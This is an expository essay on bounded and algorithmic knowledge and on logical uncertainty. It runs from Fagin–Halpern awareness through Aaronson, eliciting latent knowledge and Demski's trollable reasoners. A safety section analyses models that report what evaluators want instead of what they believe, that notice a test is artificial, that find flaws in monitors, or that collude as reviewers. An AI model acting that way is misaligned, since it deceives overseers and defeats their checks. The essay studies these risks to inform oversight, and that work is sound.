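An agent's *implicit knowledge* is whatever follows from her information, and her *explicit knowledge* is what she has worked out or can work out within her means. In 1988 Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern linked the two with a third notion, *awareness*. Each agent is aware of some set of sentences, and she explicitly knows a sentence if she implicitly knows it and is aware of it.

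This works well for a child who has never heard of prime numbers, but badly for Ola, who becomes aware of the question as soon as somebody asks it and still can't answer. The set of sentences can be anything, so a modeller can leave this one out, but that records Ola's failure without explaining it.

Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, explain such failures by giving each agent an algorithm as well as data. The algorithm takes a sentence and the agent's data, and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has *algorithmic knowledge* of the sentence if the algorithm returns "Yes". "No" means that she doesn't know the sentence to be true, though it may be, and "?" means that she can't compute whether she knows it.

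As it stands, this defines belief rather than knowledge, because an algorithm can be wrong. Halpern and colleagues call an algorithm sound if it returns "Yes" only for sentences the agent implicitly knows and "No" only for sentences she doesn't. Soundness is easy to achieve, since an algorithm that always returns "?" is sound. If the algorithm is sound, and the agent counts as "aware" of a sentence when the algorithm answers "Yes" or "No", then algorithmic knowledge is exactly implicit knowledge plus awareness.

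It matters that the algorithm belongs to the agent. Suppose one program always prints "Yes" and another always prints "No". One of them gives the right answer to whether 6,299 is prime, and Ola can run both, but she doesn't know which to trust. For the same reason, a code isn't threatened just because a program that breaks it exists. Every composite number has a short program that prints its factors, because someone who knew the factors could write them into it. The threat depends on whether an opponent has such a program or can find one.

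Encryption clearly shows the difference between data and algorithm. An eavesdropper who intercepts an encrypted message may have all the information that determines its content, and so know the content implicitly, but without the key she has no practical way to work it out. Halpern and colleagues point out that the sender is fairly sure what data the eavesdropper has and is mainly unsure what algorithm she has.

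The weak point of this account is that an agent knows whatever her algorithm eventually outputs, even if that takes a century. Halpern and colleagues assume that the algorithm finishes within one "round" of the system, but the modeller decides how long a round is. In 2001 Ho Ngoc Duc attached a time limit to each claim of knowledge, so that an agent knows a fact "within n units of time". He also assumed that every agent could prove whatever she knew. Soysal objects that people know many theorems because an expert told them, and couldn't prove them.

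### A few seconds to answer

Soysal's own account starts from a common view in philosophy that to know something is to be able to act on it. Ola has never thought about 19,822 + 2, but she gives the answer as soon as anyone asks, so she seems to have known it all along. A baseball player who would need three hours to calculate where the ball will land does not know where it will land.

The definition therefore includes a time limit, ε, of a few seconds. An agent believes a claim if her algorithm would answer "Yes" to it within ε, and she knows the claim if the answer is also correct. She rules out any impossible world that does not agree with every answer she can give within that time.

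The time limit solves a puzzle about competent but limited reasoners. It seems that a competent person should know at least the trivial consequences of what she knows. But every proof is a chain of trivial steps, so if she knows the result of each step, she knows every theorem and is omniscient again. Soysal's answer is that the time needed for each step adds up. Suppose each step takes Ola one second and the limit is five seconds. She knows a conclusion five steps away from a fact she can recall instantly, but not the conclusion one trivial step further. In a timed quiz, she might even know each of two claims without knowing their conjunction.

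Soysal accepts that the limit depends on context. Two people who agree about everything Ola can do may still disagree about what she knows, because they have different limits in mind.

Luck is a harder problem for mathematical knowledge. If Ola says "Yes" whenever someone asks whether a number is prime, she is right about 6,299, and by the basic definition she knows that it is prime. Soysal treats correctness as a minimum and suggests stronger conditions, such as requiring the belief to be true in nearby possible worlds too. That condition doesn't rule out Ola's lucky answer, since 6,299 is prime in all of them. A better condition, which Soysal mentions in a footnote, is that the method must be reliable for similar questions. Ola's method isn't, because she would also say "Yes" to 6,303, which is divisible by 3.

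The most serious problem is that a yes-or-no question can contain the answer it is meant to test for. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson 2011) discusses an example by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, because the product equals 40² − 3². Far fewer can quickly name the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content. If being able to confirm a fact is enough for knowing it, these people know the factors of 1591 before anyone has mentioned 43 or 37. By the same standard, a laptop would count as knowing the factors of every 2,048-bit number that is the product of two 1,024-bit primes, including those that protect bank traffic, because it can multiply two such primes in a fraction of a second.

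Soysal also offers a broader reading, in which "Yes" stands for any behaviour that would satisfy the agent's desires if the claim were true. On this reading, the laptop doesn't know the factors, because it can't use them to decrypt anything. But whether it counts as knowing them then depends on which behaviour the observer chooses to look at.

### Families of questions

Aaronson proposes that much of what people call knowledge is having a good algorithm for a whole family of questions. Complexity theorists study how the time an algorithm needs grows with the size n of the question, and they usually call growth like n or n² efficient and growth like 2^n inefficient. The multiplication method taught in school takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers, while every published factoring method for ordinary computers becomes impractical at much smaller n. A person may be able to confirm that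 43 × 37 = 1591 but not to factor 1591, because she has a fast algorithm for multiplication but not for factoring.

On this approach, an agent can know all the consequences of what she knows without being omniscient. In 1965 the computer scientist Alan Cobham gave axioms for "efficiently computable". Under these axioms, addition and multiplication are efficiently computable, and so is any function made by feeding the output of one efficient function into another, or by repeating an efficient function a limited number of times if its outputs don't grow. The axioms generate exactly the functions computable in polynomial time, meaning at most about n^c steps for an input of length n and some fixed c. An agent could know how to compute all these functions and still be unable to factor large numbers, if no polynomial-time factoring algorithm exists.

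Aaronson admits that the approach leaves gaps, because the same question belongs to many families. For example, "Is 432,150 composite?" belongs to a hard family, questions about large numbers in general, and to a trivial one, questions about numbers that end in 0. He suggests that a person knows the answer if she has a fast method for some family and recognises that the question belongs to it. That recognition is also knowledge, so part of the original problem remains.

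Growth rates also can't be used to judge how hard a single question is. Computing perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take about 10^60 steps. This is efficient by the theory's definition because the number is fixed, but nobody can carry out that many steps. For a particular system and question, a limit in seconds or dollars is more informative than the distinction between polynomial and exponential growth.

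### Getting a secret out of a machine

Cryptographers have their own definition of knowledge, because they want to let one party prove that she knows a secret without revealing it. Under this definition, a machine knows a secret if an efficient program, called a *knowledge extractor*, can recover the secret by running the machine. The extractor may rewind the machine to an earlier state and run it again with a different input.

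In a toy version of Claus Schnorr's identification protocol, for example, the machine claims to know an exponent x such that 2^x leaves remainder 13 when divided by 23.

1. The machine picks a random number r and sends the remainder of 2^r.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge c.
3. The machine replies with s = r + cx, reduced modulo 11 because the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps.
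4. The verifier checks that 2^s has the same remainder as 2^r × 13^c.

One reply doesn't reveal x, because r is random and secret. The extractor gets two replies for the same r by rewinding the machine to the end of step 1. Suppose the machine answers the challenge 3 with 3, and the challenge 5 with 6. Subtracting r + 3x = 3 from r + 5x = 6 gives 2x = 3 modulo 11, so x = 7. As a check, 2^7 = 128, which is 13 modulo 23. Real versions use numbers with hundreds of digits, but the subtraction is still easy. A machine that can answer most challenges must therefore have x in a form that a simple program can recover.

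This definition suits software because people can copy and rewind a program. It is informative only if the extractor couldn't have found the secret without the machine. An extractor asked for 43 × 37 can ignore the machine and multiply, so by this definition every machine knows the product.

Aaronson makes a similar point about the claim that a waterfall computes chess moves. In principle, someone could label the waterfall's states to encode good moves, but they would have to work out the moves first. The claim has content only if the translation method is too weak to play chess by itself. The same condition should apply to claims to have read a fact out of a neural network.

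### Four test cases

The table compares three possible meanings of the claim that a laptop knows a fact. The laptop has ordinary mathematical software and ten seconds to answer each question.

| Fact | It follows from what the laptop has | The laptop can confirm it when shown the answer | The laptop can produce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The product of two 1,000-digit numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
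| The two prime factors of a 2,048-bit encryption number | Yes | Yes | No |
| The next prime after 2^43,112,609 − 1 | Yes | No | No |
| A proof that is easy to check but hard to find | Yes | Yes | No |

In Hintikka's model, a fact only has to follow logically for the laptop to know it, so the laptop knows all four facts in the table. If confirming the answer is enough, as on the simple reading of Soysal's definition, the laptop knows three of the four. If the laptop has to produce the answer, it knows only the product.

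The multiplication shows why the budget matters. The school method takes about a million single-digit multiplications. These alone would take a person almost 12 days at one per second without a break, so she knows the product if her budget is a month but not if it is ten seconds.

More computing time hardly helps with factoring the 2,048-bit number. In 2020 a team factored an 829-bit number using the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core. The usual running-time formula for their method suggests that 2,048 bits would take very roughly a hundred billion times as much work. A large enough quantum computer could factor the number much faster.

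In 2011, 2^43,112,609 − 1 was the largest known prime. Aaronson asks why nobody could break the record at once by naming "the first prime larger than that". Exactly one number fits the description, and a search is certain to find it. He answers that an efficient algorithm is known for writing out the digits of 2^k − 1, but none is known that provably finds the next prime with similar efficiency. By the 1/ln N rule, the next prime is probably around 30 million higher. Even to confirm a candidate, a computer would have to show that every number in between, each about 13 million digits long, is composite.

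This case also exposes a weakness in Aaronson's criterion. He notes that if somebody proved Cramér's conjecture, a bound on the gaps between primes, the next prime would count as known. But such a proof wouldn't identify that prime, and finding it would take exactly as long as before.

In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel described the gap between checking a proof and finding one. A machine can find any proof of limited length by trying every possible string of symbols, but for a proof of 1,000 binary symbols that means up to 2^1000 strings. A laptop could derive every theorem if time didn't matter, but it may be unable to settle a given theorem in ten seconds. Once somebody supplies a proof, the laptop can store the result and answer immediately.

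A claim that a system knows something is therefore incomplete until it states three things:

- the query, including any hints it contains;
- the budget of time, money or attempts;
- the reliability of the answers over a stated family of questions.

Adamczewski's results on open conjectures, described earlier, give the success rate on a fixed set, with a cap on spending for each conjecture.

### Answers a model ranks first and never gives

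Researchers do not agree on what it means for a language model to know something. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro et al., 2024) compares definitions from philosophy, including true belief and justified true belief, and reports a survey of 100 philosophers and computer scientists. The respondents disagreed about which definition is right and whether language models can really know things. Researchers can still measure what a model does when given a specified query and amount of computation.

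In *Inside-Out*, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues (2025) put factual questions to three small open-weight models and collected correct and incorrect candidate answers to each. They measured knowledge as the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer ranked higher. They ranked the candidates once by the model's observable probabilities and once with a simple classifier trained on its internal activations. The classifier's ranking gave knowledge scores that were on average 40% higher in relative terms. For some questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 samples.

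The result resembles the case of the 2,048-bit number, because the classifier only had to recognise an answer the researchers supplied. The classifier was probably too simple to have known the facts itself, so this case passes the test that the waterfall fails. The 40% figure applies to small models from 2024 or earlier and to memorised facts, and may be quite different for current models or for mathematical derivations.

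A thousand failures also don't show that a model can never give an answer. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the answer, 1,000 attempts will all fail about 90% of the time. If a million users each asked the question once, about 100 of them would get the answer.

### No guarantee of an honest answer

A model that could give the right answer may still give a different one. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to train an AI system to report honestly what it believes, even about facts its trainers can't check. Friedl, Ward and colleagues stated this problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). Under their definitions, an answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most likely.

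One of their examples is a model that learns to classify code as correct or incorrect. A human engineer grades its answers, and the training code is simple enough that she is always right. The model could learn to give its own best judgement or to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies give the same answers throughout training and earn the same reward. They give different answers later, on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

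Friedl and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation, and suppose the training method has no preference among agents that perform optimally in training. Then the method may produce an agent that predicts the evaluator instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, and the agent can learn to predict them, then every fully capable agent ends up predicting the evaluator. This stronger result needs further conditions, such as that the agent's answers affect nothing in its environment except its reward.

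Despite the paper's title, its main theorem shows only that training can't guarantee honesty, not how likely training is to go wrong. Real training methods may well produce some solutions more often than others, perhaps because those solutions are simpler, which could make honesty more or less likely. The theorem also applies only to methods that depend on the agent's behaviour. Trainers who could read a model's beliefs from its internal activations might be able to reward honesty directly.

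Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its trainers describe the world with the same variables, so every question has a clear meaning for both. They further assume that all agents make optimal use of their models of the world, which makes the agents logically omniscient. They mention that an AI might know more than its trainers just because it has more computing power, but don't consider this possibility further.

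The assumption of unlimited computation doesn't fit the code example well. The engineer has the code that the bug follows from, but she can't work out that the bug is there. If she had no computational limits, she could miss it only because she lacked information. Dropping the assumption probably wouldn't help the trainers, though, since the argument needs only two policies that agree during training. It would also add another way to fail, because an honest model that hadn't worked out the right answer might give a wrong one.

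### When to count a derivable fact as known

A safety argument may have to assume something about an AI's knowledge long before anyone can measure it. The cautious assumption depends on what the plan needs:

- If the plan works only while the AI is ignorant of a fact, assume that it knows the fact as soon as it could derive it.
- If the plan works only when the AI uses a fact, don't assume that it knows the fact until it has reliably used it under similar conditions.

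Suppose a company tests whether a model misbehaves when nobody seems to be watching, but the file dates and invented names in the test would let a careful reader work out that the situation is artificial. The test depends on the model not knowing this, so the company should assume that the model has noticed, even if it never says so. Good behaviour in the test is then weak evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching.

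Now suppose the company gives the model a manual, and two rules in different chapters together imply that it must never delete a certain log. This safeguard depends on the model combining the two rules, so the company should test whether it does, or state the conclusion explicitly. Halpern and colleagues describe computer network designers who similarly avoid relying on an inference. They have one computer keep sending a message to another until it receives an acknowledgement, even though the sender may already be able to infer that the message arrived, for example from something a third computer sent.

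The evidence from trained models supports both rules. Gekhman's experiment shows that a model's failure to give the right answer in 1,000 samples is poor evidence that it doesn't know the answer. The theorem of Friedl and colleagues shows that a plan can't rely on a model to report honestly, even when the model has the answer.

Taken literally, the rule about ignorance is too strict. The factors of an encryption key follow from a public number, so the company would have to assume that the AI knows them and that encryption is useless. "Could derive" has to mean that the AI could derive the fact with the most resources it might plausibly get, including extra copies, outside computers and human help, with a margin for better methods. An AI with those resources probably couldn't factor a well-chosen 2,048-bit number, but it probably could find a flaw in a short monitoring program.

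The two rules can also produce an estimate that is too pessimistic. Suppose one copy of a model writes code and another copy reviews it, and the company thinks each copy has between a 20% and a 70% chance of noticing a certain security flaw. The plan fails only if the writer notices the flaw and the reviewer misses it. Following both rules, the company assumes a 70% chance that the writer notices it and an 80% chance that the reviewer misses it, which gives a 56% chance of failure. But if both copies have the same chance p of noticing the flaw and search independently, the chance of failure is p(1 − p), which is never more than 25%.

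The lower figure may not be the right one, because the writer may have more time than the reviewer, or the reviewer may notice the flaw and keep quiet. Still, 56% is a worst-case bound and shouldn't be read as anyone's actual credence. Someone who wants a forecast should estimate p for each role and how strongly the two outcomes depend on each other.

Confidence that a fact is too hard to derive usually rests on unproved conjectures. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard for ordinary computers. Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems have solutions that can be checked efficiently but not found efficiently. Nobody has proved this either, and Aaronson describes three known barriers that rule out large classes of proofs.

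Even a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't show that factoring is hard. Factoring is probably not among the hardest problems in NP, so it might be easy even if those are not. And a theorem about how the difficulty of factoring grows with the size of the number wouldn't show that 2,048-bit numbers are hard to factor in practice.

The main reason to trust the encryption is that many capable people have looked for a fast factoring method and published none. This is weaker evidence that the encryption would hold against an AI system that can do original mathematics, because the system might find a method that people missed. Most plans that depend on an AI's ignorance have far less support than encryption does. Hardly anyone has looked for flaws in a particular company's monitoring program, so the absence of known flaws is weak evidence that they are hard to find.

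## Probabilities for a reasoner who has not finished deducing

A reviewer whose probabilities are coherent must be certain whether a monitoring program has a flaw once they have read its code. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, discuss the statistician Leonard Savage's 1967 complaint about such demands. To be coherent, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit first, even if the computing costs more than the prize. Savage suspected that any attempt to build the cost of thinking into the theory of probability would lead to paradox. Several philosophers and statisticians have nevertheless tried to allow partial confidence in mathematical claims by dropping some of the requirements of coherence.

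### Two tickets on one program

Suppose a program has two print instructions, far apart in the code. The first prints 0 if condition A holds, and the second prints 1 if condition B holds. Both conditions are complicated, but a careful comparison shows that exactly one of them holds for any input, so the program always prints exactly one digit. A reviewer has the code and the input but hasn't run the program or compared the conditions. She has considered each condition separately and thinks each probably holds, so she gives credence 0.7 to "it prints 0" and 0.7 to "it prints 1".

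A ticket that pays $1 if the program prints 0 is worth 70 cents to her, and so is a ticket that pays $1 if it prints 1. If a bookmaker sells her both at that price, she pays $1.40 and collects $1, so she loses 40 cents whichever digit appears.

The bookmaker can do this without knowing the output, as long as he knows that the program never prints both digits. A bookmaker who had run the program could take more. If it prints 0, he sells her the worthless ticket on 1 for 70 cents and buys a ticket on 0 from her for the same price. She then has to pay out $1 on the ticket she sold, so she loses $1 overall.

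Cutting both credences to 0.5 would protect her from the bookmaker who has only compared the conditions, but she would still lose a dollar to the one who has run the program. Full coherence requires protection from both, so she would have to know the output. A more realistic theory should explain when losing the 40 cents is a fault in her reasoning, without treating it as a fault that she hasn't run the program.

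### Only what she has worked out

I. J. Good proposed probabilities that change through thinking alone, which he called evolving or dynamic probabilities. In his standard example, a chess player can see the whole position and knows all the rules, but the probability she assigns to winning still changes as she analyses. On this view, the reviewer may keep her two credences of 0.7 until she compares the conditions, and then has to revise them. Good also thought that a rational person weighs the expected benefit of more thinking against the time and effort it takes. This gives a sensible answer to Savage, since a person shouldn't calculate the digit of pi if the prize is too small.

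Good also suggested that an assistant could keep a person coherent by hiding facts from her. Seidenfeld and colleagues illustrate this with the sixth decimal of pi. The assistant draws 10^16 random points in a circle and tells a statistician only that a share of 0.63661977236 fell inside some region. She started with no opinion about the region's share of the circle's area, and is now more than 99.9% sure that it lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The assistant knows that the region is a square with its corners on the circle, which covers exactly 2/π of the area, so a share in that range means that the sixth decimal of pi is 2. The statistician's credences stay coherent because she never learns which region it was. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that it is unclear how, in general, to find a substitute problem that leaves out exactly the facts a person has failed to work out.

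In 1967, Ian Hacking made the most permissive proposal. He counted a sentence as possible for a person if she doesn't know it to be false, and required her credences to respect only the logical relations she knows. A bookmaker who profits from a relation she hasn't noticed shows only that he knows more than she does. Under this rule, the reviewer's credences are acceptable until she works out that the program prints exactly one digit, after which they must add up to 1.

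So a reviewer who never compares anything never breaks the rule. Seidenfeld and colleagues ask what still distinguishes coherent credences from incoherent ones if each person decides which possibilities count.

A common objection is that Hacking's rule gives no guidance about relations that someone suspects but hasn't proved, which is the stage where most mathematical work happens. Suppose the reviewer tests the conditions on twenty inputs, finds that they never both hold, and becomes 90% sure that they never do. Under Hacking's rule she may keep her total of 1.4, because she doesn't yet know the relation. But she is then willing to pay $1.40 for the two tickets, when by her own estimate they are together worth at most 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $2 = $1.10. Good's approach has the same gap, because it allows thinking to change a probability but gives no rule for how much a suspicion should change it.

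### Entailment as something to learn

In 1983 Daniel Garber extended Bayesian probability theory to let a reasoner assign probabilities to logical relations it suspects but has not proved. He wanted to explain how old evidence can support a new theory. Astronomers, for example, had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists became more confident in general relativity because they had learned that it entails a shift they already knew about.

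Garber added a new sentence "A entails B" to the language for each pair of sentences A and B. The reasoner can give this sentence any credence and can update on it when she finds a proof. She has to respect one rule about it:

P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B").

In words, wherever A is true and A entails B, B is true too. Let K be the sentence "the code entails that the program doesn't print both digits". The reviewer is certain of the code, so the program can print both only if K is false. This gives

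P(prints 0) + P(prints 1) = P(prints at least one) + P(prints both) ≤ 1 + (1 − P(K)).

Her total of 1.4 is acceptable if her credence in K is at most 0.6. If she is 90% sure of K, the total can't exceed 1.1. Her credences therefore have to fall as she becomes more confident in K, well before she has a proof.

Garber's theory is too strict because it still requires the reasoner to know every truth that follows from the meanings of "and", "or", "not" and "if" alone. Pettigrew's student, who is 70% confident of Peirce's law while she fills in the truth table, would count as irrational. A truth table for a hundred basic sentences has 2^100 rows, so nobody could meet this requirement by filling in tables. The theory is also too loose, because its rule for the new sentence "A entails B" doesn't make that sentence mean entailment. The rule also holds if the sentence means only that A and B are both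 true.

### Limited sets and impossible worlds

Haim Gaifman (2004) required coherence only within a limited set of sentences. The reasoner's credences must respect every relation that has a proof using only sentences in the set. The reviewer's two credences of 0.7 are acceptable if her set contains only sentences about the output, but not if it also contains the intermediate steps that connect the two conditions, even if she hasn't put those steps together. A careless reviewer can therefore violate Gaifman's requirement without violating Hacking's, and a computer could check for violations if the set is finite.

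The result depends heavily on which sentences are in the set. If the proof needs even one step from outside the set, the set puts no limit on the reviewer's total, however strongly she suspects the relation. She can add her suspicion to the set as another sentence, as Garber does, but Gaifman's theory doesn't require this.

Impossible worlds let a reasoner spread her credence over cases that logic rules out but that she has not ruled out. The reviewer has four cases to consider. If she treats the two conditions as independent, her credences are as follows.

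| What the program prints | Before she compares the conditions | After she proves that it prints exactly one digit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Only 1 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.49 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0 |

The probabilities of the cases in which the program prints 0 add up to 0.7, and so do those of the cases in which it prints 1. Buying both tickets looks like a fair bet to her. She would gain 60 cents if the program prints both digits, lose 40 cents if it prints one and lose $1.40 if it prints neither, and these outcomes average to zero when weighted by her probabilities. When she finds the proof, she drops the two impossible cases and rescales the others. A suspicion works the same way, because being 90% sure that the program can't print both digits means giving that case a probability of at most 0.1.

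As with the impossible worlds in theories of knowledge, this approach needs a rule for which cases to include. *On Learning to Prove* (Huang 2019) uses Jaakko Hintikka's system of descriptions. Each description lists the kinds of objects that exist and how they are related, up to a fixed number of nested uses of "every" and "some". Some descriptions contain contradictions that show up only when more nesting is allowed. Huang's reasoner must not give a description zero credence until she has refuted it. The number of descriptions grows faster than exponentially with the depth of nesting, so Huang treats the proposal as a thought experiment.

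### How incoherent is she?

Seidenfeld and colleagues accept that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent, and measure how incoherent it is. One of their measures, the rate of loss, divides the bettor's guaranteed loss by the sum of the most she could lose on each ticket. The reviewer's rate of loss is 0.40/1.40, or about 29%. If her credences had both been 0.51, perhaps because of rounding, it would have been about 2%.

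They also criticise the proposals of Garber, Gaifman and Hacking for not explaining how the reasoner should make decisions. Their own theory can guide some decisions. Suppose someone offers the reviewer a new ticket that pays $1 if the program prints 0 and $3 if it prints 1. Any price between $1.60 and $2.40 leaves her rate of loss at 29%. The obvious price, 0.7 × $1 + 0.7 × $3 = $2.80, would let a bookmaker raise it to 37.5%.

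Bayes' rule still helps someone who starts out incoherent. In the pi example, the statistician can know from the start that the region is the square, with no assistant hiding anything, and still spread her credence over many values of 2/π. This is incoherent because 2/π has only one value. If she updates on the random points, her credence almost certainly concentrates on the true value and her incoherence shrinks towards zero.

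But the reviewer can't always use this measure on herself. To calculate the 29%, she has to know that the program never prints both digits, which is the relation she hasn't worked out.

The objection about suspected relations therefore still partly holds. Garber's theory and impossible worlds ensure that a 90% suspicion affects the reviewer's other credences, but neither explains why twenty successful tests should make her 90% sure and not 5%. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, argues that nobody can answer this for a single mathematical question, because the best credence for it is its truth value. He compares methods for assigning credences by their average score over a whole family of questions, with a fixed limit on computation. If two conditions that passed twenty tests turned out to be exclusive in 900 of 1,000 similar programs, 90% would be a good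 credence for the reviewer. MacFie admits that the choice of family is partly subjective. Garrabrant's group instead requires that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from the reasoner's credences as she revises them.

### A program that does the opposite

No computer program can be fully coherent about arithmetic, even with unlimited time for each sentence. A coherent reasoner who accepts PA gives credence 1 to its theorems and 0 to the sentences it refutes. Take any program C that computes a credence for every sentence of arithmetic, and write another program D that does the following:

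1. D constructs the sentence "D prints 1". (A standard technique lets a program refer to its own code.)
2. D runs C on this sentence.
3. If the credence is above 0.5, D prints 0. Otherwise, D prints 1.

D always stops, so writing out its whole run gives a PA proof of what D prints. If C gives the sentence more than 0.5, D prints 0, and PA refutes the sentence. If C gives it 0.5 or less, D prints 1, and PA proves the sentence. In both cases, C's credence is on the wrong side of the 0.5 threshold.

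So, assuming that PA is consistent, C can't give every theorem 1 and every refutable sentence 0, or even keep all the theorems above 0.5 and all the refutable sentences below it. Logicians call the two sets *recursively inseparable*, which means that no program that always stops can separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. Searching for a proof and a refutation at the same time doesn't work, because the search never ends if PA can neither prove nor refute the sentence.

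The argument doesn't apply to a finite set of sentences like Gaifman's, because a program can store the right answers. It also doesn't rule out a program that keeps revising its credences and eventually gets each theorem right.

### Which priors can anyone define?

Coherent credences about arithmetic might be precisely definable even if nobody can compute them. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, investigate how far this is possible. They start with two requirements that the philosopher Hilary Putnam set for a formal theory of evidence: its language must be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities must be accessible to its users. They take the first to require at least the language of arithmetic, and regard computable probabilities as the ideal for the second.

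In 1982 Gaifman and Marc Snir proposed priors that assign credence 1 to every truth of arithmetic and leave only empirical matters uncertain. Mercier and colleagues show that no formula of arithmetic can define such a prior. If one could, "has credence 1" would define truth in arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved no formula of arithmetic can do.

Requiring certainty only about the theorems of PA doesn't solve the problem if the prior keeps another of Gaifman's conditions. Under this condition, the credence that some number has a property must be the limit, as n grows, of the credence that one of the first n numbers has it. If Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is true, PA can verify each case by calculation. The credence that there is a counterexample among the first n even numbers is then 0 for every n. The limit is also 0, so the reasoner must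 be certain of the conjecture even if PA can't prove it. Mercier and colleagues extend this argument to every sentence of arithmetic, so the prior is again certain of every truth and Tarski's theorem rules it out.

If Gaifman's condition is also dropped, definable priors exist. One construction goes through a list of all the sentences. It accepts each sentence that is consistent with PA and everything accepted so far, and accepts the negation of any sentence that is not. Accepted sentences get credence 1 and the others get 0. A weighted average of several such priors, built from different empirical assumptions, gives some sentences credences between 0 and 1.

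A program can approximate these priors with a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right value, but nobody can tell when they have settled. Mercier and colleagues prove that no prior of this kind is easier to compute. No program can even produce guesses that only rise towards the right value, each of which would give a lower bound such as "the probability is at least 0.6".

Mercier and colleagues conclude that a prior computable only in the limit is as useless in practice as one that nobody can define. This seems too harsh, because a reasoner can use the guesses along the way if they are good enough. Garrabrant's group, for example, built an algorithm whose credences are computable at every stage and converge to a coherent prior. Mercier and colleagues suggest impossible worlds as a next step. A reasoner who has learned both A and "if A, then B" would then have to be certain of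 B, but she wouldn't have to know any theorem in advance.

### When somebody else chooses the proofs

A reasoner with computable credences has to learn theorems bit by bit, and the order can affect what she believes in the meantime. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Abram Demski proved that an adversary can exploit this without showing her anything false. The simplest version of the proof is mainly Scott Garrabrant's. It applies to any reasoner who updates on each new theorem by Bayes' rule and whose credences are computable, respect the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and never assign a theorem probability 0.

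Suppose she gives credence 0.7 to some sentence x, such as "the program prints 0". To lower it, the adversary takes these steps:

1. He finds a theorem t that would get a credence of at most 0.5 from her if she assumed x. Such a theorem must exist. Otherwise her credences given x would separate the theorems of PA from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.
2. He shows her a proof of "if x, then t". This is a theorem because t is one.
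3. She rules out the cases in which x is true and t is false. These made up at least half of her credence in x, while the cases in which x is false are unaffected. Her odds on x fall by at least half.
4. He repeats this with a new theorem.

Her odds on x start at 7 to 3. If each proof exactly halves them, her credence is 0.54 after one proof, 0.07 after five and 0.002 after ten. The adversary can then do the same to "not x", and twenty more proofs bring her credence in x above 0.999. He can keep moving her credence up and down until someone proves or refutes x.

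The trick works because he shows her the implication without telling her that t is true. If she had considered x and t independent, a proof of t would return her credence in x to 0.7. The implication holds only because t is true, so it is no evidence against x. Demski compares the effect to learning of the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the same size as the original. The proof uses the axiom of choice, and people who find the conclusion incredible may become less confident in that axiom.

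Demski's version of the theorem concerns reasoners who update on the fact that a sentence is provable and who trust that provable sentences are true. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he later called the coherence assumption behind it highly questionable. Garrabrant's version doesn't use that assumption, so the problem largely remains even if Demski's doubt is justified. A follow-up, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, suggests that the manipulation is fairly easy, because an adversary who can't find proofs strong enough to halve the odds can use weaker ones.

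An overseer who relies on an AI system for lemmas could be in this position, even if a kernel has checked every lemma. She can partly protect herself by choosing the questions, or by having another system look for results that support the opposite conclusion. Demski was more worried about reasoners who mislead themselves. A reasoner who decides which proofs to look for next is choosing her own evidence, and might accidentally find them in a misleading order.

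Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that limits the manipulation. The reasoner imagines a sequence of sentences drawn one by one at random from a fixed distribution in which every sentence has some chance. The sequence leaves out any sentence that contradicts the earlier ones by the logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone. Her credence in x is the probability that x appears somewhere in the sequence. When she sees a proof of a sentence, she updates on that sentence coming next in the sequence, not merely on its being true.

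Until the earlier sentences settle x, there is a chance that nature reads out x next, and her credence in x can't fall below that chance. Likewise, it can't rise above one minus the chance of "not x". If x has a chance of 0.02 and "not x" has a chance of 0.03, her credence stays between 0.02 and 0.97 whatever the adversary shows her. A program can compute her credences to any accuracy at each stage. They also converge, and the limit depends only on which sentences she eventually sees, not on their order. If she eventually sees every theorem of PA, the limit is fully coherent.

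Under such a prior, the reviewer could start with her two credences of 0.7, because "it prints 0" and "it prints 1" don't contradict each other in that simple logic. Once she has seen a proof that the program never prints both, her credences can add up to at most 1.

The protection is weak for most sentences. As a commenter on Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* pointed out, the sentences' chances of being drawn add up to 1, so only finitely many can be large. Fewer than 100 sentences can have a chance above 0.01, and for nearly all the others the limits allow the probability to swing between 0.01 and 0.99. The commenter was especially concerned about infinite families of similar sentences, since only a few members of each family can get much protection. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* looks for an extension that, instead of drawing single sentences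 at random, draws programs that each print a list of sentences.

Eisenstat's reasoner also never suspects that someone is choosing which proofs she sees. After a hundred proofs that all count against x, she expects the next sentence to come from the same fixed distribution. A person who saw someone take only blue balls out of a mixed pit would soon realise that he was choosing them, and would stop treating each one as evidence about the rest. Demski thought that a reasoner who could model how the adversary chose proofs might be able to discount them, but he hadn't found a good way to build such a model.

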